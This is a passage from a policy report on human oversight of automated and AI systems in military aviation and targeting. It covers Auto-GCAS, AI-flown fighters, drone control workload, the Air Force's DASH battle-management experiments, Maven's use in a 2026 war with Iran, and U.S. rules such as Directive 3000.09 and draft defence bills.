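Auto-GCAS makes one short manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, but Auto-GCAS shows when it is about to act, with two arrowheads on the head-up display that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery. An error in the map or the aircraft's position could still cause a wrong manoeuvre, which the pilot would need the paddle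 switch to override.

### Aircraft saved and what pilots thought

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor, in another jet, repeatedly radioed him to recover. Less than four seconds before it would have crashed, the student's aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had flown the recovery until he reviewed the head-up display recording.

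The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited Auto-GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Such counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system. The F-22 has a simpler version that uses a preset altitude. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits this version with three saves, while Lockheed Martin confirms only one.

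Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights. If those recoveries represent the conditions pilots meet, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2%. Engineers could run so many tests because they could point the aircraft at a known hill and see whether it pulled up in time.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. Its ability to avoid false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued the reliability they had seen in tests, the arrowheads that let them anticipate the recovery, and a manoeuvre that matched how they had learned to fly. Test pilots know a system unusually well, however. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) studied F-16 pilots in ordinary service.

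In the first year of that study, Ho and colleagues found that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, tended to blame the system's faults on hardware, and trusted it more as it saved lives. To the researchers' surprise, pilots also reported that an activation did not harm their reputation. A pilot who feared ridicule might switch the system off.

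Both studies raise the possibility that the arrowheads change how pilots fly. A pilot who can see exactly how much room remains might use all of it and treat the system as a combat tool. Interviews cannot establish whether this happens, but researchers could find out by comparing flight recordings of how low and how steeply the same pilots flew with and without the arrowheads.

### Why the same design would not work for choosing targets

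Pilots accepted software that overrides them partly because it does so only when they almost certainly want it to. Hardly any pilot intends to hit the ground, so the software does not have to guess the pilot's goal. The terrain is also where the map shows it and is not disguised. If the software acts by mistake, the pilot usually loses a few seconds and perhaps the chance to attack, though an unwanted climb could be dangerous in close formation or under fire.

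Choosing a target has none of these advantages. The software must infer a target's identity, which an enemy may be trying to hide, and the pilot may want to hold fire even on a correctly identified enemy. The crew may never find out whether the label was right, and cannot take back a mistaken shot. The record of Auto-GCAS is therefore good evidence for letting software briefly take control of an aircraft to prevent a crash, but it provides very little evidence about whether to let software fire.

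Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground. AFRL's system for preventing mid-air collisions can choose among nine manoeuvres, and the aircraft must agree on a solution by exchanging data, which an enemy aircraft would not do. In 2017 AFRL successfully flight-tested a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft, but at the time it lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for service aircraft.

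Adoption has spread slowly but continues. Shapiro recounts that the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s because of accident data that ignored flying hours. Pete Mapes, a military doctor, later added the hours and showed how large a share of deaths the system could prevent. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported the Navy's plans in September 2026. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry signed a contract in December, worth tens of millions of dollars, for a system that can take over an F-16 whose pilot has lost consciousness.

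### Fighters flown by AI with a pilot aboard

Auto-GCAS flies the aircraft for a few seconds, but an AI agent can fly whole engagements in the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA used for its dogfighting software. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the Air Force, riding in the front seat as the AI manoeuvred at more than 550 miles an hour against a crewed jet. DARPA said the safety pilots aboard during the programme's earlier dogfights could switch the AI off but never needed to.

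In April 2026, the X-62A's AI flew 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet in eight flights. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that the AI used live readings from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. A second programme tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its operators set. Such rules authorise tasks in advance and can work faster than a pilot's veto. But a rule such as "stay 500 metres from the other aircraft" fails if the sensor gives the wrong position for that aircraft.

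The Air Force and DARPA have since converted ordinary F-16s under the VENOM programme. DARPA (2026) describes a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control, while pilots stay aboard to monitor the agents. The conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, which probably makes it easier for the pilot to go back to flying a familiar aircraft.

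A switch can hand control to the pilot instantly, but the pilot also needs to know what the aircraft is doing. The attention experiments described earlier suggest that whether the pilot knows this depends on where they have been looking. A test of the VENOM switch should therefore measure both whether the switch works and how long pilots take to fly well after an unexpected handover.

On 3 November 2026, the Swedish company Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agents in its Gripen E fighter (Kolibowski, 2026, *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*). An agent controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* says the agents train over millions of simulated flight hours and could support a pilot or fly an uncrewed aircraft. Saab says it built in safety and control from the start, but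 that general assurance does not specify how a pilot would stop the agent or how quickly it would respond.

### Flying the aircraft and firing the weapon

None of these flight tests is evidence that AI can safely decide when to fire. The intercepts and the VENOM flights tested control of the aircraft and its sensors. In separate Gripen E trials in 2025, an agent made by the German company Helsing flew the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire, but the pilot controlled the trigger.

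Even so, whoever controls the flight path influences the shot. In the earlier example, two aircraft closing at 600 metres per second gave the pilot 30 seconds to check a contact 18 kilometres from the decision point. If the agent turned so that they closed at 200 metres per second, the pilot would have 90 seconds. An agent trained to reach a firing position quickly would tend to close faster, leaving the pilot less time to question the cue to fire.

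The agent may also point the sensors. If it points them only at the contact it has chosen to attack, the pilot may never see the evidence that would have changed the decision. A pilot who approves weapons use needs the power to order a turn away or another sensor reading, as well as to refuse the shot.

### Several drones and one pilot

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet drones designed to fly with crewed fighters. The U.S. Air Force has ordered two types, the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, and wants at least 500 of them by 2032. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that F-22 pilots will be the first to command them from the air. Work on the controls has focused on touchscreens like tablets, which pilots would use while flying their own aircraft.

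The Air Force has not settled how many drones one pilot will command, but past proposals range from three to eight. Suppose each drone needs the pilot's approval once every two minutes, and a proper check takes 15 seconds. Checking requests from three drones would take 45 seconds of every two minutes, and checking requests from eight would take the whole two minutes. A pilot with eight drones would have to stop flying or approve requests without checking them.

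Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, gave a similar warning at a conference on simulation and training on 1 December 2026: "We risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected." He wants lethal decisions to become largely intuitive, with an interface as simple as a phone's. A simple interface would save time, but it can hide conflicts between sensors. It would be better to reduce the number of decisions, for instance by authorising routine movements in advance, and to keep the evidence available for decisions that involve weapons.

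Someone other than the fighter pilot may approve a shot. Boeing says that in an Australian test in December 2025, an F/A-18F found a target and shared its track, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised an MQ-28 drone to fire. This relieves the fighter crew of one task, but the approving operator depends on a track from another aircraft.

Training can help pilots learn what such a drone will do. A 2021 commentary published by the U.S. Naval Institute recommends that aviators train with autonomous wingmen in flight, and that crews know which conditions make the AI's decisions less reliable. It also proposes specialists who would approve software updates and override decisions that fall outside set limits. Those specialists would probably work at a higher headquarters, so they could more easily keep a bad update from reaching the squadron than stop a shot in progress.

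### When the link fails

A drone that loses its radio link can go home, circle and wait, or carry on with its last task. Whether it can still fire depends on the type of control. Under management by consent, the drone needs human approval to fire, so an enemy can prevent an attack by jamming the link. Under management by exception, the drone fires unless it receives a veto, so jamming leaves the human unable to stop it. A safer design would cancel any pending attack as soon as the link fails, even though this gives an enemy more reason to jam it.

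Flying home can also be dangerous, because friendly forces may mistake a silent drone flying towards them for an incoming missile, as the crew of the Gettysburg did with two Super Hornets. Planners can reduce this risk by agreeing a return route and height before the flight and giving them to every air defence crew in the area.

A drone with an intact link may still be unable to carry out an order. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* concerns an FQ-42 prototype that crashed in April 2026 because of an autopilot fault. An abort command that passes through a faulty autopilot may fail when the pilot needs it, so the control that blocks weapon release should not depend on the software that flies the drone.

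### The last moment to abort

A pilot can abort a drone's attack only if the warning comes early enough to complete every step before weapon release. Suppose the pilot takes six seconds to notice a warning about a target, eight to check it and one to send the abort order, and the link and the drone take another two. The warning must then appear at least 17 seconds before release, or 32 seconds if the pilot is first busy for 15 seconds with a request from another drone.

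The time on the pilot's display can therefore be misleading. If the countdown shows 10 seconds to release, a pilot who has just seen the warning does not have time to check it and get an order through, which would take at least 11 seconds. The pilot could still abort without checking, which takes about three seconds. Designers could mark both limits on the countdown so that the pilot knows when to stop checking and abort.

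If a drone is guiding a missile it has released, an order to divert or destroy the missile must travel from the fighter to the drone and then to the missile, and either link may fail. Once the missile is guiding itself with its own radar, the pilot may have no way to send it commands, even though the drone still responds to every command.

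## AI recommendations in air command: exercises, combat use and officers' attitudes

By the time a pilot can abort an attack, other people have usually chosen the target, the weapon and the route. Planners make some of these choices before take-off, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a ground station or a radar aircraft, make others during the flight. If their software recommends the wrong building, the pilot receives coordinates that look like any others and may have no way to discover the mistake. Human control over the strike then depends on what the planners and battle managers could check.

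The U.S. Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. The 13 include matching a target with the best available weapon and building a course of action, a plan that adds supporting aircraft, jamming, refuelling and timing. Battle managers often lack the authority to order the plan carried out. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an official article by Henley, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who heads the Air Force team studying these decisions, as saying that their job is to "package the options for the general." The general can refuse every option but may not know what the software left out.

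### The DASH experiments

Since 2025, the Air Force has tested AI tools for battle managers in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Companies and a team of military programmers write the tools, and crews try them in simulated battles. In May 2026, a larger experiment called MASH linked tools for three successive decisions. The table gives the Air Force's own results.

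| Experiment | Crews | Decision | Speed | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | American and Canadian | What action to take about a unit or event | Seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | American | Which weapon to use on a target | Ten plans in 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes by hand | About 70% from one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | American, Canadian and British | Complete courses of action | Under a minute, against 19 minutes by hand | 97% from the best tool, 48% by hand |
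| MASH, May 2026 | U.S. Air Force and Space Force | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure yet |

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that an officer said after DASH 1 that the machines' errors were "on par with human error". Accounts of the speed gain in DASH 2 conflict. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave the speeds in the table, from which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools produced plans 400 times as fast as people did. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund put the gain at sixteen-fold. Neither article explains the difference.

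The officers also disagreed about the quality of the AI's recommendations. Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. But Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was as accurate as people. One change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of its recommendations that were valid from 70% to more than 90%.

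People also write plans that would not work, but a tool with the same error rate produces far more of them because it generates more plans. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, about 1,800 of each tool's solutions were not, and a crew reading all 6,000 in that hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their suggestions so crews did not have to read them all, but a crew that reads only the top three of about 300 options for a problem is relying on the software to have put sound ones there.

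### How good the best tool was

The DASH 3 result is the strongest published evidence that these tools can plan well. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, also reports that the team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant outputs). In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund cautioned that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of new documents, which the software retained but people forgot. He added that the company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

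The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Seven teams entered, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. A commander who had to choose a tool before the test could have chosen a much worse one.

DASH 3 hardly tested the weakness Claude had described. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls weather a key focus of the experiment, but Ohlund told Henley it was not a primary one. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff simulated its effects by hand, for example by announcing an airfield closure. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

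### What battle managers can check

An AI tool is most useful when it suggests something the crew would not have thought of, but the crew is also least able to judge such suggestions. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that DASH 2 had made him consider satellites for a task he would normally give to a reconnaissance aircraft, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. One DASH 3 participant, who had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, might gain a lot from a suggestion to jam a radar but could not easily tell whether the jamming would work.

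Some of the tools gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. In the experiments on explanations described earlier, people became more confident but no better at spotting bad advice. Telling the crew that the weapon needs clear sky would help more, because they could check that against the forecast.

Linking AI tools makes their results harder to check because each tool works from the previous one's output. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 73% of the time. A battle manager who sees only the finished plan may not notice that the first tool misidentified the target.

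Crews choosing among ten plans can be stricter than a pilot given a single hostile label, because rejecting a sound plan does little harm when the tool has offered nine others. This advantage disappears if all ten plans share a flaw, such as the wrong target location.

### How the Air Force judged whether a plan was usable

In its request for proposals for DASH 3, reproduced on BidNet Direct, a website that lists government tenders, the Air Force wanted to know how fast the human-machine team decided, how many opportunities for a decision it missed, how accurate its decisions were and how confident the operator was in them. Neither these questions nor Henley's article establishes who would decide whether a plan was "viable and tactically valid". Assessors who knew which plans came from software might have scored them differently. A fairer method would be to give experienced planners all the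 plans in the same format, without saying who or what wrote them.

In MASH, the crews who used the tools also evaluated them, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This helps improve software quickly but is a poor way to measure its performance. Practice may also explain part of the gains. In DASH 1, crews ran one scenario without the tools and then similar ones with them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The MASH figure in the table comes from one captain, who compared his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was continuing.

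In another DASH in July 2026, a member of the Space Force led a crew, and the scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software measured each trial as it happened, but gives no figures for speed or quality. None of these accounts gives the share of bad plans that crews rejected or the share of good plans they accepted. Both figures are needed to judge how well people supervise the software, so the experiments show only how well it plans.

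### Maven and the strikes on Iran

American forces used command software on a much larger scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines video, satellite images and intelligence reports. Its functions include detecting objects in images, managing targets and planning operations, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said American forces used it in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

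Maven's speed is better documented than its accuracy. CSET reports that, before the war, an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. The Pentagon said that classified use rose by 89% in a month during the air campaign, but that figure measures demand rather than accuracy. The Pentagon gave Breaking Defense no specific examples of what the software had produced, and both it and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor (2026).

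Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has changed since then, so these rates may not apply to the war. But an approving officer would need figures like these to know when to send an image back to an analyst.

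On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Accounts of the part AI played differ:

- Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- A source told CBS News that the military's language model mainly sifted intelligence reports and that people still drove the targeting. CBS could not verify whether the military had used the model in this strike.
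- Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

The newsletter's headline goes further than the findings it relays, which include several causes. The accounts may also disagree less than they seem to, because an officer who approves a target without rechecking an old database entry has made a human error, even if the software's speed or polish encouraged it. More automation might also have helped. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report on failures in the target database, says some targeting experts want software to compare entries with public maps and flag anomalies for people to review.

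*Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after its introduction. The rise does not by itself show that AI caused the harm, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

### Threat warnings in the cockpit

Another wartime tool sent information straight to aircrew. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports how Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 May 2026. Top Secret intelligence about Iranian threats had to be converted to the lower Secret level before crews could see it, which took 20 to 30 minutes by hand. With AI "bots", nine people could get it to cockpits and drone control stations in two to three seconds.

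The time saved could matter a great deal. A mobile missile launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 to 15 kilometres in the time the old process took, but only about 25 metres in three seconds. However, the intelligence may already be old when the software receives it, and faster delivery does not shorten that earlier delay.

Conley said that the command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but Seck's article includes none of it. Conley is the only source for that claim and for the delivery time. The reported testimony also doesn't cover what the command told crews about the tool's reliability. Crews would need to know how old a reported position was, how often the tool showed threats that were not there and how often it missed real ones.

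Even a fairly unreliable warning can be worth obeying, because avoiding a threat usually takes only extra time and fuel. If being shot down is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, a crew should turn away whenever the chance of a real threat on its route exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Attacking the same position would require much stronger evidence. The more dangerous mistake for these crews is an error of omission, in which they assume a route is safe because the map shows no threats.

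Conley said that the command had put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Conley seems to have meant that people supervised the transfers without handling each one. Ohlund used the phrase differently in SIGNAL Media's interview, describing a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after the computer has produced, sorted and prioritised all the recommendations. By the definitions used earlier, that is management by consent, because the machine still waits for approval. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone what happens if the person on the loop does nothing.

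### What officers and pilots think of these tools

In 2025, Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment on trust in AI in the U.S. military. In this kind of experiment, respondents judge descriptions of systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature, such as a requirement for human approval, affects their judgments. According to Kahn and colleagues, this study and a related one by Lushenko and Sparrow found that military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI."

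Those answers describe what officers would want from a system before they use one. They do not show whether the same officers would reject a bad recommendation, and in the Army experiment described earlier, aviators' stated trust did not predict their use of automation. A military buyer could still use the answers to learn which safeguards officers expect.

In *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, French researchers Donnot, Hauret and colleagues put operational fighter pilots in a simulated combat mission with software that calculated flight paths. They gave more weight to what pilots did than to what they felt, and used cases of too little and too much trust to write design guidelines. The abstract does not give the number of pilots or the frequency of each problem, so the study is better evidence that both problems arise than of which is more common.

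In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, Dantas (2026) asked three Brazilian fighter pilots to rate a language-model assistant that answers questions using passages it finds in tactical manuals. Average scores for its answers to five questions ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the model. The pilots were satisfied with its speed but thought the relevance of the passages it found needed the most improvement. High ratings from three pilots do not establish whether a pilot would notice a fluent answer based on the wrong passage.

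Experience can increase or reduce trust in AI tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic but came to trust the tools, although she called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions". Such an output saves time as a starting point if the user can find the remaining 20%. The War Zone describes a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. His decision was algorithm aversion only if flying with the assistant was safer than flying without it.

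In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O’Neill (2022) draw on interviews with experts and users in defence, universities and industry to argue that more human oversight of the technology will not by itself prevent misuse. In their view, trust also depends on training, command structures and commanders who understand AI well enough to challenge it. For instance, a junior battle manager who spots a bad plan can stop it only if headquarters allows time for an objection and someone senior listens.

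### Whether speed leaves more room for judgement

Commanders argue that faster information improves human decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said that AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop. Stanley similarly wants software to process the data so that people can apply context and legal judgement. This argument is a good one, because most of the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting operation were probably not weighing evidence about each target, and spending hours copying data between systems does not make a decision more careful.

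Critics reply that the time saved is used for more strikes. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warns that people may rely too much on the system and fail to double-check it. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify targets was quietly eroding. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

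The two sides disagree mainly about what headquarters do with the time they save. Suppose preparing a target takes 60 minutes and reviewing it takes ten. If software cuts preparation to one minute, an officer can use the same 70 minutes to review one target for 69 minutes or six targets for ten minutes each. With a one-minute review, the officer could handle 35. In MASH, the captain's team used the time for four or five additional tasks, though the experiment may have encouraged teams to do more.

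A high tempo does not by itself make careful review impossible. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work, which 21 people can do in one eight-hour shift each. Reviewing 5,000 would take 105 people. The number of strikes in a day is also a poor measure of how long anyone spent on each target, because planners may have approved many of the first day's targets before the war.

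If staffing does not keep up, however, mistakes can grow faster than the number of strikes. Suppose 1% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so two wrong strikes go ahead. At 5,000 targets, hurried reviewers who catch only 20% would let 40 through. Even if better software halved the share of wrong targets, 20 wrong strikes would still go ahead.

Anecdotes about how quickly officers approve targets are weak evidence of which description fits a real headquarters. According to early reports, Israeli officers had only seconds to review targets proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of confidence level, which they made before officers reviewed any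 individual target.

An experiment could settle much of the argument. Researchers would plant known errors among mostly sound recommendations, randomly assign crews to receive different volumes of recommendations, and measure what share of the errors they caught and how many sound recommendations they rejected. If crews caught the same share of errors at high volume as at low, commanders could fairly claim that the software had left people in control. If that share fell as volume rose and crews still approved nearly everything, the critics would be right about the headquarters tested.

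Investigators could use records from the Iran war to check whether the same thing happened in combat. They would need to know how long each reviewer spent, what evidence the reviewer opened, which targets the reviewer refused and what later investigation found at each site. A low refusal rate could result from either good recommendations or careless review. Investigators would also need to count the targets that escaped during longer reviews to assess the case for speed.

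## What military rules require of displays, training and override

Whether anyone collects such evidence depends partly on what the rules require before a system enters service. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its provisions on displays, training and switches are more detailed than that phrase suggests, but they don't set a standard for how often people must catch the system's mistakes.

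### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A weapon's interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they must take and which the system will take. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

A status display could have helped the Patriot crew who readied their launchers in 2003 without realising that the system would then fire. But a status display can correctly show that every component is working even when the label beside a contact is wrong. The directive does not require any indication of how likely that label is to be right.

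The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and must review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including enemy action. A service could meet this requirement by teaching crews the error rate for each condition they can recognise, or by giving them a general warning that the software makes mistakes. A general warning might only encourage overtrust, as explaining an aid's errors did in Dzindolet's experiments.

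Weapons must go through realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. After the first operational tests, the services must test further changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. They must also show that they can reprogram the AI quickly. The demand for retesting conflicts with the demand for speed when engineers can retrain a classifier between flights.

The directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the possible causes of failure, along with jamming and decoys. If a false label leads a pilot to shoot down a friendly aircraft, the shootdown can therefore count as a failure of the weapon system, and designers must reduce the likelihood of such failures to an acceptable level. Officials thus have good grounds for testing how crews respond to bad advice, though no clause requires them to.

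Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon's interface and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed aircraft against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, but they must still follow the rules on interfaces, training and testing. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit that description when they defend against missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

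A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can fire without waiting for approval.

### Software that only recommends

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Their software may find, track and identify potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank them and time the shot. The fighter in the opening example appears to fit this definition, so the rules on displays and training would apply to its "hostile" label.

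The directive covers only weapon systems, so it probably excludes headquarters planning software, even if the software proposes the target, the weapon and the aim point. The boundary is arguable because the directive relies on a separate military dictionary to define "weapon system". But Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that extending the directive to planning would be a "big change".

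Whether the directive covers software therefore seems to depend more on the software's place in the system than on how strongly it influences the decision. Where the directive applies, it is enough that the operator decides which targets to engage, even if the operator has no evidence about the target besides the software's output.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it and required a review every year after that. The updated directive must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that systems in service should be robust, steerable and controllable, but none of this wording specifies what an operator must be shown or how much time the operator must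 have.

The deadline fell in early September. No revision appears to have been published by early December 2026, so this section assesses the 2023 text.

Observers disagree about the direction of the change. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats the memorandum as part of a more careful approach. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes unease in the Senate about the administration's changes to military AI policy, including a January order that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. An annual review could be used to update the rules for software that changes monthly, or to remove a safeguard each year.

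### What Congress proposed

Both chambers drafted AI rules for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, but the House draft deals more directly with recommendations. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee version from May 2026, would give the Pentagon a year to extend its policies to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force. The section lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage.

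The new policies would have to include "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operator intervention and override, as well as testing and training in proportion to the risk. The Pentagon would set those requirements. It would also report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

Clark argues for covering planning software because conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, whereas an AI planner's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight but worries that officials will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

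The Senate committee's draft is more specific. According to Liang, it would require that operators have adequate monitoring data, a way to intervene or stop the system, and fail-safe manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses. Those records could capture the false labels that crews rejected, which accident inquiries rarely count. The Pentagon's test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

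Much of this text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The levels rate the weapon's risk without specifying what the person must know, check or be able to stop, so the phrase remains as vague as before.

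The bill's reach is also uncertain. It would require reviews of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which might again exclude planning software. Another exception would allow a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary of Defense found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. Such a finding would be hard to defend without measuring how much the human supervisors contribute.

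The Senate draft also includes the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, connect with a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. An officer may have responsibility without control if they must answer for a strike that nothing on the screen gave them reason to question.

Negotiators then combined the two chambers' bills in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released this text on 8 December, when it was still a bill. Negotiators can rewrite or drop either chamber's proposals, so the earlier drafts are evidence of what the committees wanted, not of what the military will have to do.

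### Britain, the Political Declaration and the United Nations

The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024) is broader than the American directive because it covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. Understanding an output goes further than knowing the system's status. A confidence display would be one way to support that understanding, though the principle does not specify a method.

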